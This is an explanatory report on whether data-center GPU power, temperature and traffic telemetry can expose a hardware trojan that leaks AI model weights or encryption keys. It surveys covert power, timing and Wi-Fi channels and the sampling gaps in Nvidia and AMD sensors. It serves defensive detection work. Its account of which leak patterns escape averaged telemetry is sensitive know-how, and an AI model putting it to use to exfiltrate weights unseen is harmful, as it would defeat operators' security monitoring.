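# Can GPU power, temperature and traffic records reveal a hardware trojan that leaks data?

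## What a leaking trojan would do and what telemetry could record

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip or circuit board during its design, manufacture or packaging. It may disable the chip, corrupt its results or leak its secrets to an outsider. AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run AI models, are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). While a model runs, they keep its weights in memory. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The same chips also handle encryption keys and customers' data.

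After copying a secret inside the chip, a trojan must also send it out. If it opened a connection to an outside server, the operator's network logs would list that connection. A more careful attacker would use a covert channel, a way of sending data through something not meant to carry it, such as the power a chip draws or the spacing between packets on a network. Data centers record power, temperature and network traffic around the clock to keep machines running. Whether those records could also expose a hidden signal depends on how strong the signal is, how much the readings normally vary, and how good the sensors are.

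### How a trojan gets in

Most companies that design chips no longer make them. They send layout files to a foundry, a factory that produces chips for many customers. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone who intercepts the files, or a single foundry employee with access to them, can swap one small circuit element for another. A software update cannot remove the change.

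Inspection is of limited help. The practical high-resolution method is to grind or etch the chip and photograph it under an electron microscope, which destroys it. Dorschel and colleagues re-analyzed published images of chips from four manufacturing generations and found, in every generation, pairs of elements that look the same or nearly the same but perform different functions. They used such pairs to design a working backdoor for a small processor core. Their result is limited to those images, and more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs.

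*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry can also put the trojan into only some of the chips. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 carry it and the buyer cuts open 3 at random, the chance that at least one of those 3 has the trojan is about 14%. Monitoring chips while they run doesn't destroy them, so the buyer can test every chip this way.

What telemetry could record depends on how the trojan operates. *AI-Enabled Covert Channel Detection in RF Receiver Architectures* (Abdelazim, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2026) divides a trojan into a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the harm. The trigger may be random, under the attacker's control or permanently on. A trojan that stays dormant until triggered can pass every acceptance test and start leaking months later, so a one-time check is a weak defense.

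### Transmitter, medium and receiver

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* as an unauthorized channel within a system that lets two cooperating parties pass information against the security policy. Hardware researchers also use the term for signals that leave the system. In either case, the trojan transmits by changing something physical, such as a chip's power draw. For data to leak, someone must be able to measure that change and know how to decode it.

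The most useful way for a defender to sort possible leaks is by the trace they leave.

Some trojans leak data by changing the chip's power draw, and with it the heat. Extra computation uses more power, so a trojan can write a pattern into the power reading by varying how much pointless work it does, which is called modulation. Operators measure power draw, but their sensors average over time and may flatten a fast pattern. The receiver could be someone with a meter on the power supply or someone who can see the operator's monitoring data. Operators install one Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes how the security firm Lava used the tool to identify 32 restricted GPUs from outside.

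Other trojans leak data by sending more bytes than the job requires. Counters on the network ports include these bytes in their totals. Flow records show where the bytes went, because they summarize which endpoints exchanged traffic, when, and how many bytes and packets they exchanged. Egress traffic, meaning whatever leaves the data center or a protected zone within it, matters most. The extra traffic is visible in these records, but it is hard to know how much the job should have sent.

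A leak need not add any bytes, however. NIST describes a *covert timing channel* as one in which one party signals through its use of a shared resource and the other reads the message from changes in response time. In a *covert storage channel*, one party writes to a place that the other later reads. On a network, the first might mean shifting when packets leave and the second altering a field that nobody checks, neither of which changes the byte count. Abdelazim and colleagues list a wireless trojan from earlier research that hides data in packet timing and evades statistical tests designed to catch timing channels.

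Delays can carry a message between GPUs too. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev, 2025) describes a channel that works by making traffic compete for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. It carried over 70 kilobits per second, with errors in 4.78% of the bits. The channel used only software, with no trojan, and the receiver was another program on the same machine, so the data had not left that machine. Sending a terabyte of weights at that speed would take about three and a half years, even without errors.

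Finally, a chip can leak data through emissions such as radio waves. Ordinary data-center telemetry does not measure these emissions, so no analysis of power logs or byte counts will recover them.

### The signal and the trojan's own footprint

A defender might notice either the message or the circuitry that sends it. Extra transistors draw a little current even when idle, and more when they switch, whether or not any data gets out.

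Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, tried to detect this footprint. They distinguish a clean chip, a chip with a dormant trojan and a chip with an active one. They trained a neural network only on power measurements from clean hardware to predict each measurement from the previous 50, and their method raises an alarm when the average squared error is too large. They used an oscilloscope to measure small circuits on a programmable chip, and the trojans took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the area of the circuit they infected.

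To find the smallest disturbance the method could detect, the three researchers added random noise to clean measurements as a stand-in for a trojan. When the noise reached 3% of peak power, the method classified 80.2% of the dormant cases correctly. At 1%, it classified 55.7% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers acknowledge that real trojans may produce more structured disturbances than random noise.

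The 3% figure does not carry over to data centers. On a GPU that peaks at 700 watts, 3% would be 21 watts, and a trojan of a few hundred logic elements among tens of billions of transistors would draw far less. So ordinary power telemetry probably can't reveal a trojan on a large accelerator by the power its circuitry draws, and the defender has to look for the signal it sends. A signal sent through the power draw has to be strong enough for its receiver to read, which gives the defender a chance to detect it, but the receiver knows what pattern to expect and the defender usually does not.

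### The nearest demonstration

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) came closest to showing a trojan steal model weights, and they claim to be the first to use one for that purpose. Their target was a wireless device with an AI accelerator, a chip that a camera or phone might contain. The trojan reads the weights from memory and hides them in the Wi-Fi frames the device already sends, one byte per frame. A second radio within range collects the frames and rebuilds the model.

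The calculated leak rate on a busy Wi-Fi link was about 3,105 bytes per second. At that rate, the smallest model, at 61 kilobytes, would take 20 seconds to leak, and the largest, at 22 megabytes, just under two hours. One copy was enough when the radio signal was strong. When it was weaker, the eavesdropper had to collect nine copies and take a majority vote on each bit to recover every model accurately, which would increase the time for the largest model to nearly eighteen hours.

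The trojan added about 1% to the logic in use, and the team saw no appreciable rise in power consumption. The intended recipient of the Wi-Fi traffic received no more errors than usual at the signal strength the team chose. The prototype had no AI accelerator on board because the programmable chip was too small, so the researchers fed the weights in from outside. They tested the hidden radio link in hardware, but not a complete accelerator with a trojan in it.

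A data-center GPU, by contrast, communicates over wires and optical fiber, not Wi-Fi. To pick up a Wi-Fi signal, an eavesdropper would have to be within its typical indoor range of 30 to 50 meters, probably inside a guarded site. Data-center models are also far larger. At Barbaza and colleagues' rate, leaking a model with 100 billion one-byte weights would take about a year, and a trojan in one GPU would see only a slice of it, since such models are usually spread over several GPUs. But a 32-byte encryption key would need only 32 frames, or about a hundredth of a second, so a channel too slow to leak weights could still do harm.

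In the wireless case, neither the power draw nor the number of bytes revealed the trojan, and those are the first two things most operators would check. The evidence was in the raw radio signal, which a log of bytes sent per minute would not have kept. Abdelazim and colleagues, who include three members of Barbaza's team, trained a compact neural network on digitized samples of that signal. It recognized frames with hidden data with an average accuracy of 90.28%, rising above 97% on good connections. But the network had learned from examples of four known types of trojan, and Barbaza and colleagues warn that such a detector becomes unreliable against a new design.

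### Has anyone found one?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a trojan that leaks model weights from a data-center accelerator. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, lists trojans in GPUs and other AI chips among the ways to extract information but cites no discovered case.

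Publicly documented chip backdoors of any kind are nearly as rare. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of the chip-design software company Siemens EDA says that "there really are no documented cases" of malicious implants in the open. He adds that the hardware industry talks less than the software industry, and that the lack of public cases doesn't prove there have been none. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* covers one contested exception, in which two researchers in England announced the first real-world detection of a backdoor in a microchip. Its maker, Microsemi, said it could neither confirm nor deny the finding. The chip was not an AI accelerator. In July 2025 a Chinese agency alleged that Nvidia's H20 GPU contained backdoors, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied the allegation,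 which remains unproven.

Laboratories have separately built trojans that leak data and trojans for AI hardware. EEJournal's *Let me sail, let me sail* describes how researchers at Tallinn University of Technology put a working data-leaking trojan into real test chips, using the procedure engineers normally follow to fix late bugs. Trojans for AI hardware have mostly targeted the model's answers. HAMLOCK, described in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026), pairs a slightly altered model with two small circuits that force a wrong classification when a trigger appears in the input. *FINN-Tro* (2026) presents a trojan that lowers the accuracy of an accelerator on a programmable chip. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder could tamper with weights on an Nvidia platform, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can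 be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack used network access to management hardware rather than a trojan, and no weights leaked.

Each part of the threat is therefore plausible, but no one has observed a complete attack. Detectors are hard to evaluate because no one has a captured trojan to test them on.

### Telemetry, baselines and two ways to be wrong

Telemetry is the data that machines report continuously for operations, such as power, temperature and bytes sent. A smart electricity meter at home produces the same kind of data. A householder who suspects a neighbor of tapping her supply might use past bills and the weather to estimate that she will use 10 kilowatt-hours today, which is her baseline. If the meter shows 11.2, the residual, or the reading minus the baseline, is 1.2. She decides to investigate whenever the residual exceeds 1.

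On some days she will investigate because a guest ran the oven. The false-alarm rate is the probability that her test flags a day without theft. On other days the neighbor will take only half a kilowatt-hour, and she won't notice. The miss rate is the probability that the test passes a day with theft. Lowering the limit reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. She cannot reduce both with the same meter and baseline, but she could with a better baseline, such as the same day's reading from an identical flat next door.

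For GPUs, the baseline is the set of readings expected from a healthy GPU running a given workload. The false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging a healthy GPU, and the miss rate is the chance of passing one that leaks. Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work in a large fleet. An operator who checks 10,000 GPUs every hour with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand will get about 240 false alarms a day.

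A harder problem is that someone has to know the reference machine used for the baseline is healthy. Barbaza and colleagues object that power fingerprinting needs a trusted chip, or at least a trusted model of one, and that a buyer often has neither. A data center can partly make up for the missing reference through peer comparison, which means checking each GPU against others doing the same work at the same time. This suits the case where a foundry has altered only some of the chips. If every chip in the fleet has the same trojan and leaks in the same way, their readings will match and the comparison won't reveal the leak.

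A defender using existing records should first list the sensors and what each can resolve, because no statistical method can recover a pattern that a sensor has averaged away. The next step is to measure how power and heat normally vary during real training and inference (running a finished model). The defender can then use the sensor limits and this normal variation to compute how large a hidden signal must be to stand out. Network traffic needs a separate check, since a leak through packets may not change the power readings. The defender then has to test the resulting detector on real machines with planted signals, measuring how often it misses a signal or raises a false alarm. Because the suspect chip itself supplies many of the readings, the defender also has to check them against an independent meter.

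## How often power and temperature are measured, and what averaging hides

A power figure in a data center's monitoring database comes from a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. Firmware processes the sensor's output, driver software publishes the result, and a collection program stores some of the published values. Each stage has its own timing and can discard detail, so the database may not show a hidden signal that varies several times a second, even if the signal is clear in the sensor's output.

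### From the circuit board to the database

A GPU card draws most of its current at 12 volts through power cables. On its way to the chip, the current passes through a shunt resistor, which has a very small, known resistance. The voltage across the resistor is proportional to the current, and the current multiplied by the supply voltage gives the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several Nvidia cards apart to trace this path. On one gaming card they found 5-milliohm resistors on the front of the board, and a current-monitoring chip and a small microcontroller on the back. If 10 amps flow through one of these resistors, which is 120 watts at 12 volts, the monitoring chip measures 50 millivolts.

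The GPU then averages the measurements over a period called the averaging window and publishes a new value at regular intervals. The refresh rate is how often it publishes a new value. Software reads this value through NVML, Nvidia's programming library for managing GPUs. The command-line tool nvidia-smi, which comes with the driver, also reads from NVML. In larger installations, Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) collects readings from the GPUs in a server, and DCGM Exporter passes them to a monitoring database.

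### Tests on more than 70 GPUs

Nvidia has published little about the refresh rate and the averaging window, so Yang and colleagues worked them out by experiment. Their program switches a GPU between sleeping and heavy arithmetic, so that its power consumption follows a square wave of known height and frequency. They ran it on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations, up to the H100. For about 20 cards that they had physical access to, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the card and recorded 5,000 readings a second.

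Researchers measured the refresh rate by running a rapidly changing load and timing how long the reported figure stayed the same. A new value usually appeared every 20 milliseconds on the V100, an older data-center GPU, and every 101 milliseconds on the A100.

To find the averaging window, the team matched the period of the square wave to the refresh interval. If the GPU averaged over the whole interval, every reading would cover one high half and one low half, so all the readings would be alike. They were alike on the RTX 3090, a gaming card, but on the A100 they rose and fell. The team then calculated the readings that various window lengths would have produced, and a window of 25 milliseconds out of every 100 best matched the A100's readings.

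An A100 samples its power for only 25% of the run time, as does the H100's fastest reading. In one test, the reported power for the same 325-millisecond program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on where the sampling windows fell. A defender therefore can't see a short burst of activity between two windows in that reading. A repeating pattern is harder to miss because it usually drifts in and out of the windows.

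Yang and colleagues also checked the readings against an external meter. Nvidia claimed they were within 5 watts of the true value, but the error grew with the load, in most cases staying within about 5%. That makes sense, because manufacturers specify a resistor's tolerance as a percentage. On a GPU drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts, seven times the claimed margin.

The error hardly changes for any one card. The team plotted reported power against metered power and got an almost perfectly straight line for each GPU, but the slope differed from card to card. An operator can therefore reliably compare a GPU with its own earlier readings, but not with other GPUs in raw watts, because two healthy GPUs that both draw 700 watts might report 665 and 735. Correcting each GPU for its usual offset would allow that comparison, but it would also remove any extra draw present since the chip was installed.

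### Newer drivers and newer chips

The drivers changed while Yang and colleagues were testing, and since 2023 nvidia-smi has offered both an average over the past second and an "instantaneous" figure. On the H100, the ordinary power reading is the one-second average, and the instantaneous one covers the 25-millisecond window. Logging the average produces a smooth record that responds slowly, while logging the instantaneous reading produces a quicker record with gaps. Nvidia's current manual for nvidia-smi still lists both and excludes the A100's chip from the one-second average.

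A power reading can also cover more than its label suggests. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a central processor in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the instantaneous "GPU" reading rose when only the central processor was busy. That GPU updated its reading every 100 milliseconds but averaged power over only 20 milliseconds. The current manual lists power for the whole package separately from power for the GPU.

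As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published equivalent tests of Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Benchmarking papers give only how often the researchers requested readings, not how often the sensor updated them. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports 20 requests a second on the B200 and B300. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports ten a second on one machine and one a second on another, with gaps of up to 0.18 and 1.04 seconds respectively. Yang and colleagues have published their test program, so an operator with Blackwell GPUs could run it to measure how often the sensor updates.

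Nvidia's GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they use, which offers another way around the averaging. The difference between two readings of this counter, divided by the time between them, is the mean power over that time. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter because NVML's power figure is a one-second average, too slow to separate short phases of work. The study still reads the power figure every 50 milliseconds, but only as a smoothed diagnostic.

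### AMD's sensors

In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues repeated on two AMD chips much of what Yang's team had done on Nvidia's. They tested the MI250X, the GPU in the Frontier supercomputer, and the MI300A, which combines a GPU and a central processor. Their load alternated between one second of full work and one second idle.

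The MI250X's power reading needed a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it was still rising when the work stopped. AMD does not document the length of the averaging window. The MI300A's reading took about half a second to climb.

The energy counters on both chips did much better because they refresh every millisecond. If the total rises by 0.56 joules in one millisecond, the chip drew 560 watts in that time. Power calculated this way closely followed each switch between work and idling.

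They then switched the load faster and faster on 512 MI250X GPUs and 480 MI300As. In theory, a counter that refreshes every millisecond can follow a cycle of two milliseconds. On the MI250X, the results began to degrade when the cycle was shorter than about four milliseconds, mostly because the logging software could not read all 24 sensors on each server fast enough. On the MI300A, they began to degrade at a longer cycle.

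### Why asking more often gives no new values

McDaniel and colleagues describe measurement as three processes that run on separate clocks. The sensor takes a measurement, the driver publishes the latest value, and a program reads the published value. Reading a value does not trigger a new measurement, so a program that reads repeatedly between refreshes gets the same number each time.

A program that queries an A100 500 times a second therefore receives each value about 50 times. Ten well-timed requests a second would return the same ten new values. The extra requests show more precisely when each value changed, but a statistical test on the log has to count the 50 copies as one measurement, or it will greatly overstate the evidence.

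Published sampling rates can also overstate how often power is measured. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected most of its power traces at ten readings a second, and one H100 trace at fifty. Nvidia's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* sets DCGM Exporter to collect every 33 milliseconds for detailed benchmarking. If the H100 still refreshes its power reading every 100 milliseconds, as it did in Yang's tests, two thirds or more of the readings taken every 33 milliseconds or fifty times a second are repeats.

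### What operators store

The 33-millisecond setting is an exception. DCGM Exporter collects every 30 seconds by default, which the same Nvidia guide describes as too long for detailed benchmarking. Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)*, the documentation for a monitoring product that reads from the exporter, also gives a default of 30 seconds and recommends using the same interval for both.

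The interval was longer still at RWTH Aachen University, with one reading a minute. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes four weeks of these records from 52 servers with four H100s each.

Operators have little reason to keep more frequent readings. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), an estimate of GPU efficiency on the GB200, a Blackwell system, had a 95% confidence interval within ±0.22 percentage points over 50 minutes, even with one sample every 30 seconds. More frequent readings also take more storage. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs that logged power ten times a second would produce 100,000 values a second, compared with about 333 at the default 30-second interval.

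Sampling at that interval misses most of the time in which a hidden signal could appear. If the exporter collects a one-second average every 30 seconds, the log covers one-thirtieth of the time, and if it collects a 25-millisecond reading, the log covers less than a thousandth.

The energy counter can close that gap. Nvidia's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* includes the counter in the exporter's default list, along with board power, core and memory temperature, and PCIe and NVLink traffic. The difference between two stored totals, divided by the time between them, gives the mean power for the whole interval. Wassermann and colleagues calculated power from the counter for their one-minute record. This covers the whole interval only if the counter measures energy continuously. An operator could check this on an A100 or H100 by comparing the counter with an external meter, since those chips' instantaneous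 power readings skip three quarters of the run time.

### One signal through several sensors

Suppose a trojan makes a GPU's power rise and fall as a sine wave 5.5 times a second, reaching 20 watts above and below the mean. Averaging over a window of T seconds multiplies the height of a wave with frequency f by

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

with the angle in radians. For a one-second window, πfT is 17.28 and its sine is −1, so the factor is 1/17.28, or about 6%. The 20-watt swing shrinks to 1.2 watts. For a 25-millisecond window, πfT is 0.432 and its sine is 0.419, which gives a factor of 97%. That window preserves 19.4 of the 20 watts.

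The long window does so badly because it holds five and a half cycles. The high and low parts of each complete cycle cancel, so only the leftover half-cycle affects the average. At exactly 5 cycles a second, there would be no leftover half-cycle, and the wave would not show up in the record.

The 25-millisecond reading has a different problem, called aliasing. It arrives ten times a second, and the wave completes 0.55 of a cycle between readings. A slower wave, at 4.5 cycles a second, would complete 0.45 of a cycle between readings and could produce exactly the same values. Standard analysis software will report the slower wave. Aliasing affects any wave faster than half the rate of the readings, which here is 5 cycles a second.

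After aliasing, the analysis still shows that something in the GPU is oscillating, but at the wrong frequency, which matters when the defender compares the log with a faster meter. Small differences in the sampling interval also change the apparent frequency. With the 101-millisecond interval that Yang and colleagues measured on the A100, the same wave would appear at 4.4 cycles a second.

If the operator stores one of those readings every 30 seconds, the stored values still scatter up to 19 watts on either side of the mean, but the regular rise and fall is no longer recognizable. If the operator instead stores one-minute averages from the energy counter, at most 0.1% of the swing, or 0.02 watts, remains.

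Averaging shrinks the power swing, while sparse sampling keeps its size but loses the order of the highs and lows. Neither removes the increase in mean power. If the trojan makes its wave by doing pointless work that adds between 0 and 40 watts, the GPU draws 20 watts more on average, and the one-minute record includes those 20 watts. But the operator needs a good baseline to recognize them as extra.

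### Temperature is slower still

DCGM Exporter collects temperature every 30 seconds by default, as it does power. NVML returns temperature in whole degrees Celsius, so a change of less than one degree shows up only if it crosses a rounding boundary. Some GPUs report how many degrees remain before the maximum operating temperature instead of the temperature itself. Whole-degree precision is enough to spot an overheating machine. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, for example, reports peak temperatures of 88 °C and 87 °C for its two machines.

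Nvidia's manual describes the main reading only as the core temperature and doesn't specify where on the chip the sensor is. A sensor beside the busy circuits warms up sooner than one on the far side.

The larger obstacle is physical. Extra power has to heat the silicon, the packaging and the cooler before a thermometer registers much, and all of that material has thermal mass, meaning that it takes time to warm and to cool. In the simplest model, a power wave with a height of P watts produces a temperature wave with a height of

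R × P / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

where R is the eventual rise in degrees for each extra watt, and τ is the time constant, which measures how sluggishly the chip and cooler respond. Take illustrative values of 0.05 degrees per watt and 5 seconds. A 20-watt wave that takes ten minutes per cycle then moves the temperature by a full degree either way. At 5.5 cycles a second, the same wave moves it by about 0.006 degrees, far too little for a reading in whole degrees.

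A real chip has more than one time constant. The silicon responds much faster than the cooler, so a sensor close to the active circuits would register more than this model predicts. Even so, stored temperature records are useful mainly for changes that last minutes.

### Meters outside the chip

Some servers measure power before it reaches the GPU. Frontier and Portage, the test cluster with the MI300A chips, have Cray meters on the server's main board that refresh every 100 milliseconds and report power for each GPU package and for the whole server. Tests during product development found them accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on Portage. On Frontier, McDaniel and colleagues found that the chip's own energy counter consistently read about 9% lower than the Cray meters, which they attribute mainly to losses between the two measuring points. On Portage, two of the four chips in each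 server share supply lines with network cards, which adds a steady 30 watts to their Cray readings. Comparing an outside meter with the chip's own sensor requires accounting for such differences first.

Ordinary servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the machine and can often read its power supplies. Many racks also have metered power strips. Update rates vary by product. These meters generally measure a whole server or more. In a server with eight 700-watt GPUs, the GPUs alone can draw 5,600 watts, so a 20-watt change in one of them is less than 0.4% of the total.

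Laboratory instruments are far faster. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source power meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts. It sits between the power supply and the card. A modified riser, an adapter between the card and its slot, lets it also measure the power that arrives through the slot. It senses current by the magnetic field the current produces, rather than with a shunt resistor. The module for a card's power cable has a worst-case error of 5 watts, similar to what Nvidia claimed for its built-in sensors.

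With 20,000 readings a second, PowerSensor3 would record the 5.5-cycle wave almost perfectly. But someone has to install it inside the server, and it suits plug-in cards. Many data-center GPUs are modules that plug directly into a shared board and have no cable of their own to intercept. The sensor is therefore more practical for examining a few suspect cards on a bench than for monitoring a fleet.

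The table compares these sensors and records. The last column gives the shortest cycle of rise and fall that each can show at its true frequency. This is about twice the longer of the refresh interval and the averaging window, except where tests gave a different limit.

| Sensor or record | New value every | Each value averages over | Shortest cycle it can show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSensor3 | 0.05 ms | up to 0.05 ms | 0.1 ms | van der Vlugt and colleagues |
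| AMD MI250X, energy counter | 1 ms | 1 ms | about 4 ms in tests | McDaniel and colleagues |
| Nvidia V100, power | 20 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Nvidia A100 power; H100 instantaneous power | 100 ms | 25 ms | 200 ms | Yang and colleagues |
| Cray server meter | 100 ms | not stated | 200 ms | McDaniel and colleagues |
| AMD MI300A, power | 1 ms | undocumented; settles in about 0.5 s | about 1 s | McDaniel and colleagues |
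| Nvidia H100, average power | 100 ms | 1 s | about 2 s | Yang and colleagues |
| AMD MI250X, power | not stated | undocumented; settles in a few seconds | several seconds | McDaniel and colleagues |
| DCGM Exporter default, power | 30 s | 25 ms or 1 s, depending on GPU and field | 1 minute | Nvidia |
| DCGM Exporter default, temperature | 30 s | smoothed by thermal mass | 1 minute or more | Nvidia |
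| RWTH Aachen record, from energy counter | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes | Wassermann and colleagues |

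## How much GPU power varies in ordinary training and inference

A busy GPU's power draw can fall by 600 watts in a fraction of a second, so a hidden wave of 20 watts is small next to its normal swings. But most of those swings follow the program the GPU is running. An operator who knows the program's timing can subtract them, so only the remaining variation can mask a trojan's signal.

### Why training makes power rise and fall

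Companies train large models on thousands of GPUs that work in step. In each iteration, every GPU runs its own small batch of data through the model and works backward to calculate how each weight should change. The GPUs pool their results in an operation called all-reduce, so every copy of the model receives the same update. No GPU can start the next iteration until the slowest one has contributed its results.

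*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that during training a GPU draws close to its maximum sustained power while it computes and can fall close to idle power while it exchanges results. Power falls because the computation has ended, so it drops less in a job that keeps computing while it communicates, though most jobs still have to wait at the end of each iteration.

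A job also pauses to save checkpoints, copies of the model's state that let it resume after a failure. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that power dips between iterations every few seconds. Dips from checkpoints, restarts and faults come every few minutes, often unpredictably.

Wang and colleagues recorded power in finer detail during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further on new data. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power, and the backward pass lasted longer, with more variable power. Many jobs process several small batches before each update, so this pattern repeats within a single iteration.

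### How large and how fast the swings are

An H100 draws at most about 700 watts in sustained work and about 100 watts when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses those figures to model training power as a square wave. Jensen and colleagues give a similar drop of 80%, which would take an H100 from 700 watts to 140.

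In a production job on H100 servers, Choukse and colleagues found most of the power variation between 0.2 and 3 hertz (one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second). In a production trace that Jensen and colleagues reused, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the power draw of large jobs also oscillates over seconds to milliseconds, even when the jobs appear steady. Data-center GPUs are allowed to exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as they stay within it over a full second. A 25-millisecond power reading can catch such an overshoot, so a value above 700 watts on an H100 is not by itself a sign of trouble.

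The square-wave model shows where the swing sits in a frequency analysis. If power alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP watts, and the GPU spends a fraction d of each iteration computing, the wave contains components at the iteration rate and its multiples. The component at n times the iteration rate has a height of

(2ΔP / nπ) × |sin(nπd)|

If a GPU draws 600 watts more while computing than during the rest of each iteration, runs one iteration a second and computes for 80% of the time, its power has components of 225 watts at 1 hertz, 182 at 2 hertz, 121 at 3 hertz, 56 at 4 hertz, none at 5 hertz and 37 at 6 hertz. A fast meter would show a trojan's 20-watt wave at 5.5 hertz, in the gap between the peaks at 4 and 6 hertz, even though the raw swing is 30 times as large.

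Real jobs fill in some of the space between the peaks. Chaudhary and colleagues list three ways measured power differs from the ideal wave: GPUs draw somewhat more than idle power while communicating, iterations vary in length, and power-smoothing features round off the wave's edges. The variation in iteration length matters most to a defender because it spreads each sharp peak over neighboring frequencies.

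### Inference follows the requests

When a GPU runs a trained model for users, its power draw depends on what they ask and when. Each request has two phases. In prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation and power. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so it draws less power. A GPU with no requests goes idle.

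Servers handle many requests at once, which Wang and colleagues tested by keeping 32 in progress at all times. Requests that began together tended to finish together, so their replacements also arrived as a group, and power rose and fell at each turnover. On a pair of H200 GPUs, the turnover came every 2.6 seconds with an 8-billion-parameter model and every 6.5 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter one. These intervals are in roughly the same range as training iterations, but they depend on the length of the answers, which varies among real users' requests.

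The timing of requests had the largest effect. The team replayed two 20-minute stretches of recorded traffic on the same two H200s with the same model. During the steady stretch, the pair stayed near its power limit, and the middle 90% of readings spanned about 20 watts. During the bursty stretch, the pair switched between about 280 and 1,100 watts, and the middle 90% spanned about 1,100 watts. The steepest change was 35 watts per second in the steady stretch and 738 in the bursty one. These serving tests used the power reading that averages over about a second, so the true changes were sharper.

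Power varies much less on a fully loaded GPU than on a lightly loaded one. With prompts of 2,048 tokens, a single H200 drew more than 681 watts 95% of the time, close to its 700-watt limit. At that point, extra requests made users wait longer but hardly raised the power. Extra work from a trojan would probably do the same, since the GPU slows down to stay within its limit. The operator might then find evidence of the trojan in response times but very little in the power log.

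### Subtracting what the operator can predict

Training software usually logs when each iteration starts, so an operator with ten power readings a second can split the record into iterations, align their starts and average a few hundred of them into a baseline. Subtracting the baseline from each iteration removes the regular rise and fall, including the 600-watt drop, and leaves a residual. If a trojan's pattern changes from one iteration to the next, it mostly averages out of the baseline and stays in the residual. A pattern that repeated exactly in every iteration would be removed with the baseline, but it would carry no new data.

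A one-minute average covers many iterations, so the individual swings nearly cancel and the average depends mainly on the share of time the GPU spent computing. A GPU that draws 700 watts while computing 80% of the time and 100 watts for the rest averages 580 watts. If the computing share rises by one percentage point, the average rises by 6 watts. A ten-second checkpoint at 100 watts lowers that minute's average by 80 watts, four times the 20 watts that a trojan might add. The job log records when the checkpoint happened, so the operator can correct for it or skip that minute.

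For inference, the server's request log takes the place of the iteration log. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts power mainly from the number of requests in progress, the size of the model and the length of the requests:

P = P₀ + S × σ(z)

Here P₀ is the power of a GPU that has loaded a model but has no requests, and S is how much further its power can rise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) increases from 0 to 1 and levels off, as power does when the GPU nears its limit. The load score z grows with the number and length of requests and the size of the model.

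With the team's fitted values for an H200, an 8-billion-parameter model and requests of moderate length, the formula gives 524 watts for 8 requests in progress, 612 watts for 32 and 689 watts for 128. An idle GPU draws 121 watts. The operator uses the formula to calculate power for each second and subtracts the result from the measured power.

### Comparing a GPU with its peers

Peer comparison requires less knowledge of the job. If 1,000 GPUs in a training job are doing the same work, their median power at each moment serves as the baseline for each GPU. This works without a model of the iterations because a checkpoint lowers all the readings together.

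The operator has to choose carefully which GPUs to compare. In Wang's tests, GPUs that each held a full copy of the model produced closely matching traces. When the job instead split the model's layers across four H100s, the power peaks moved from one GPU to the next. A GPU in such a job should be compared with others that hold the same layers. Unequal work can also make traces differ. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token, the power dips appeared mainly on one of the two GPUs serving it.

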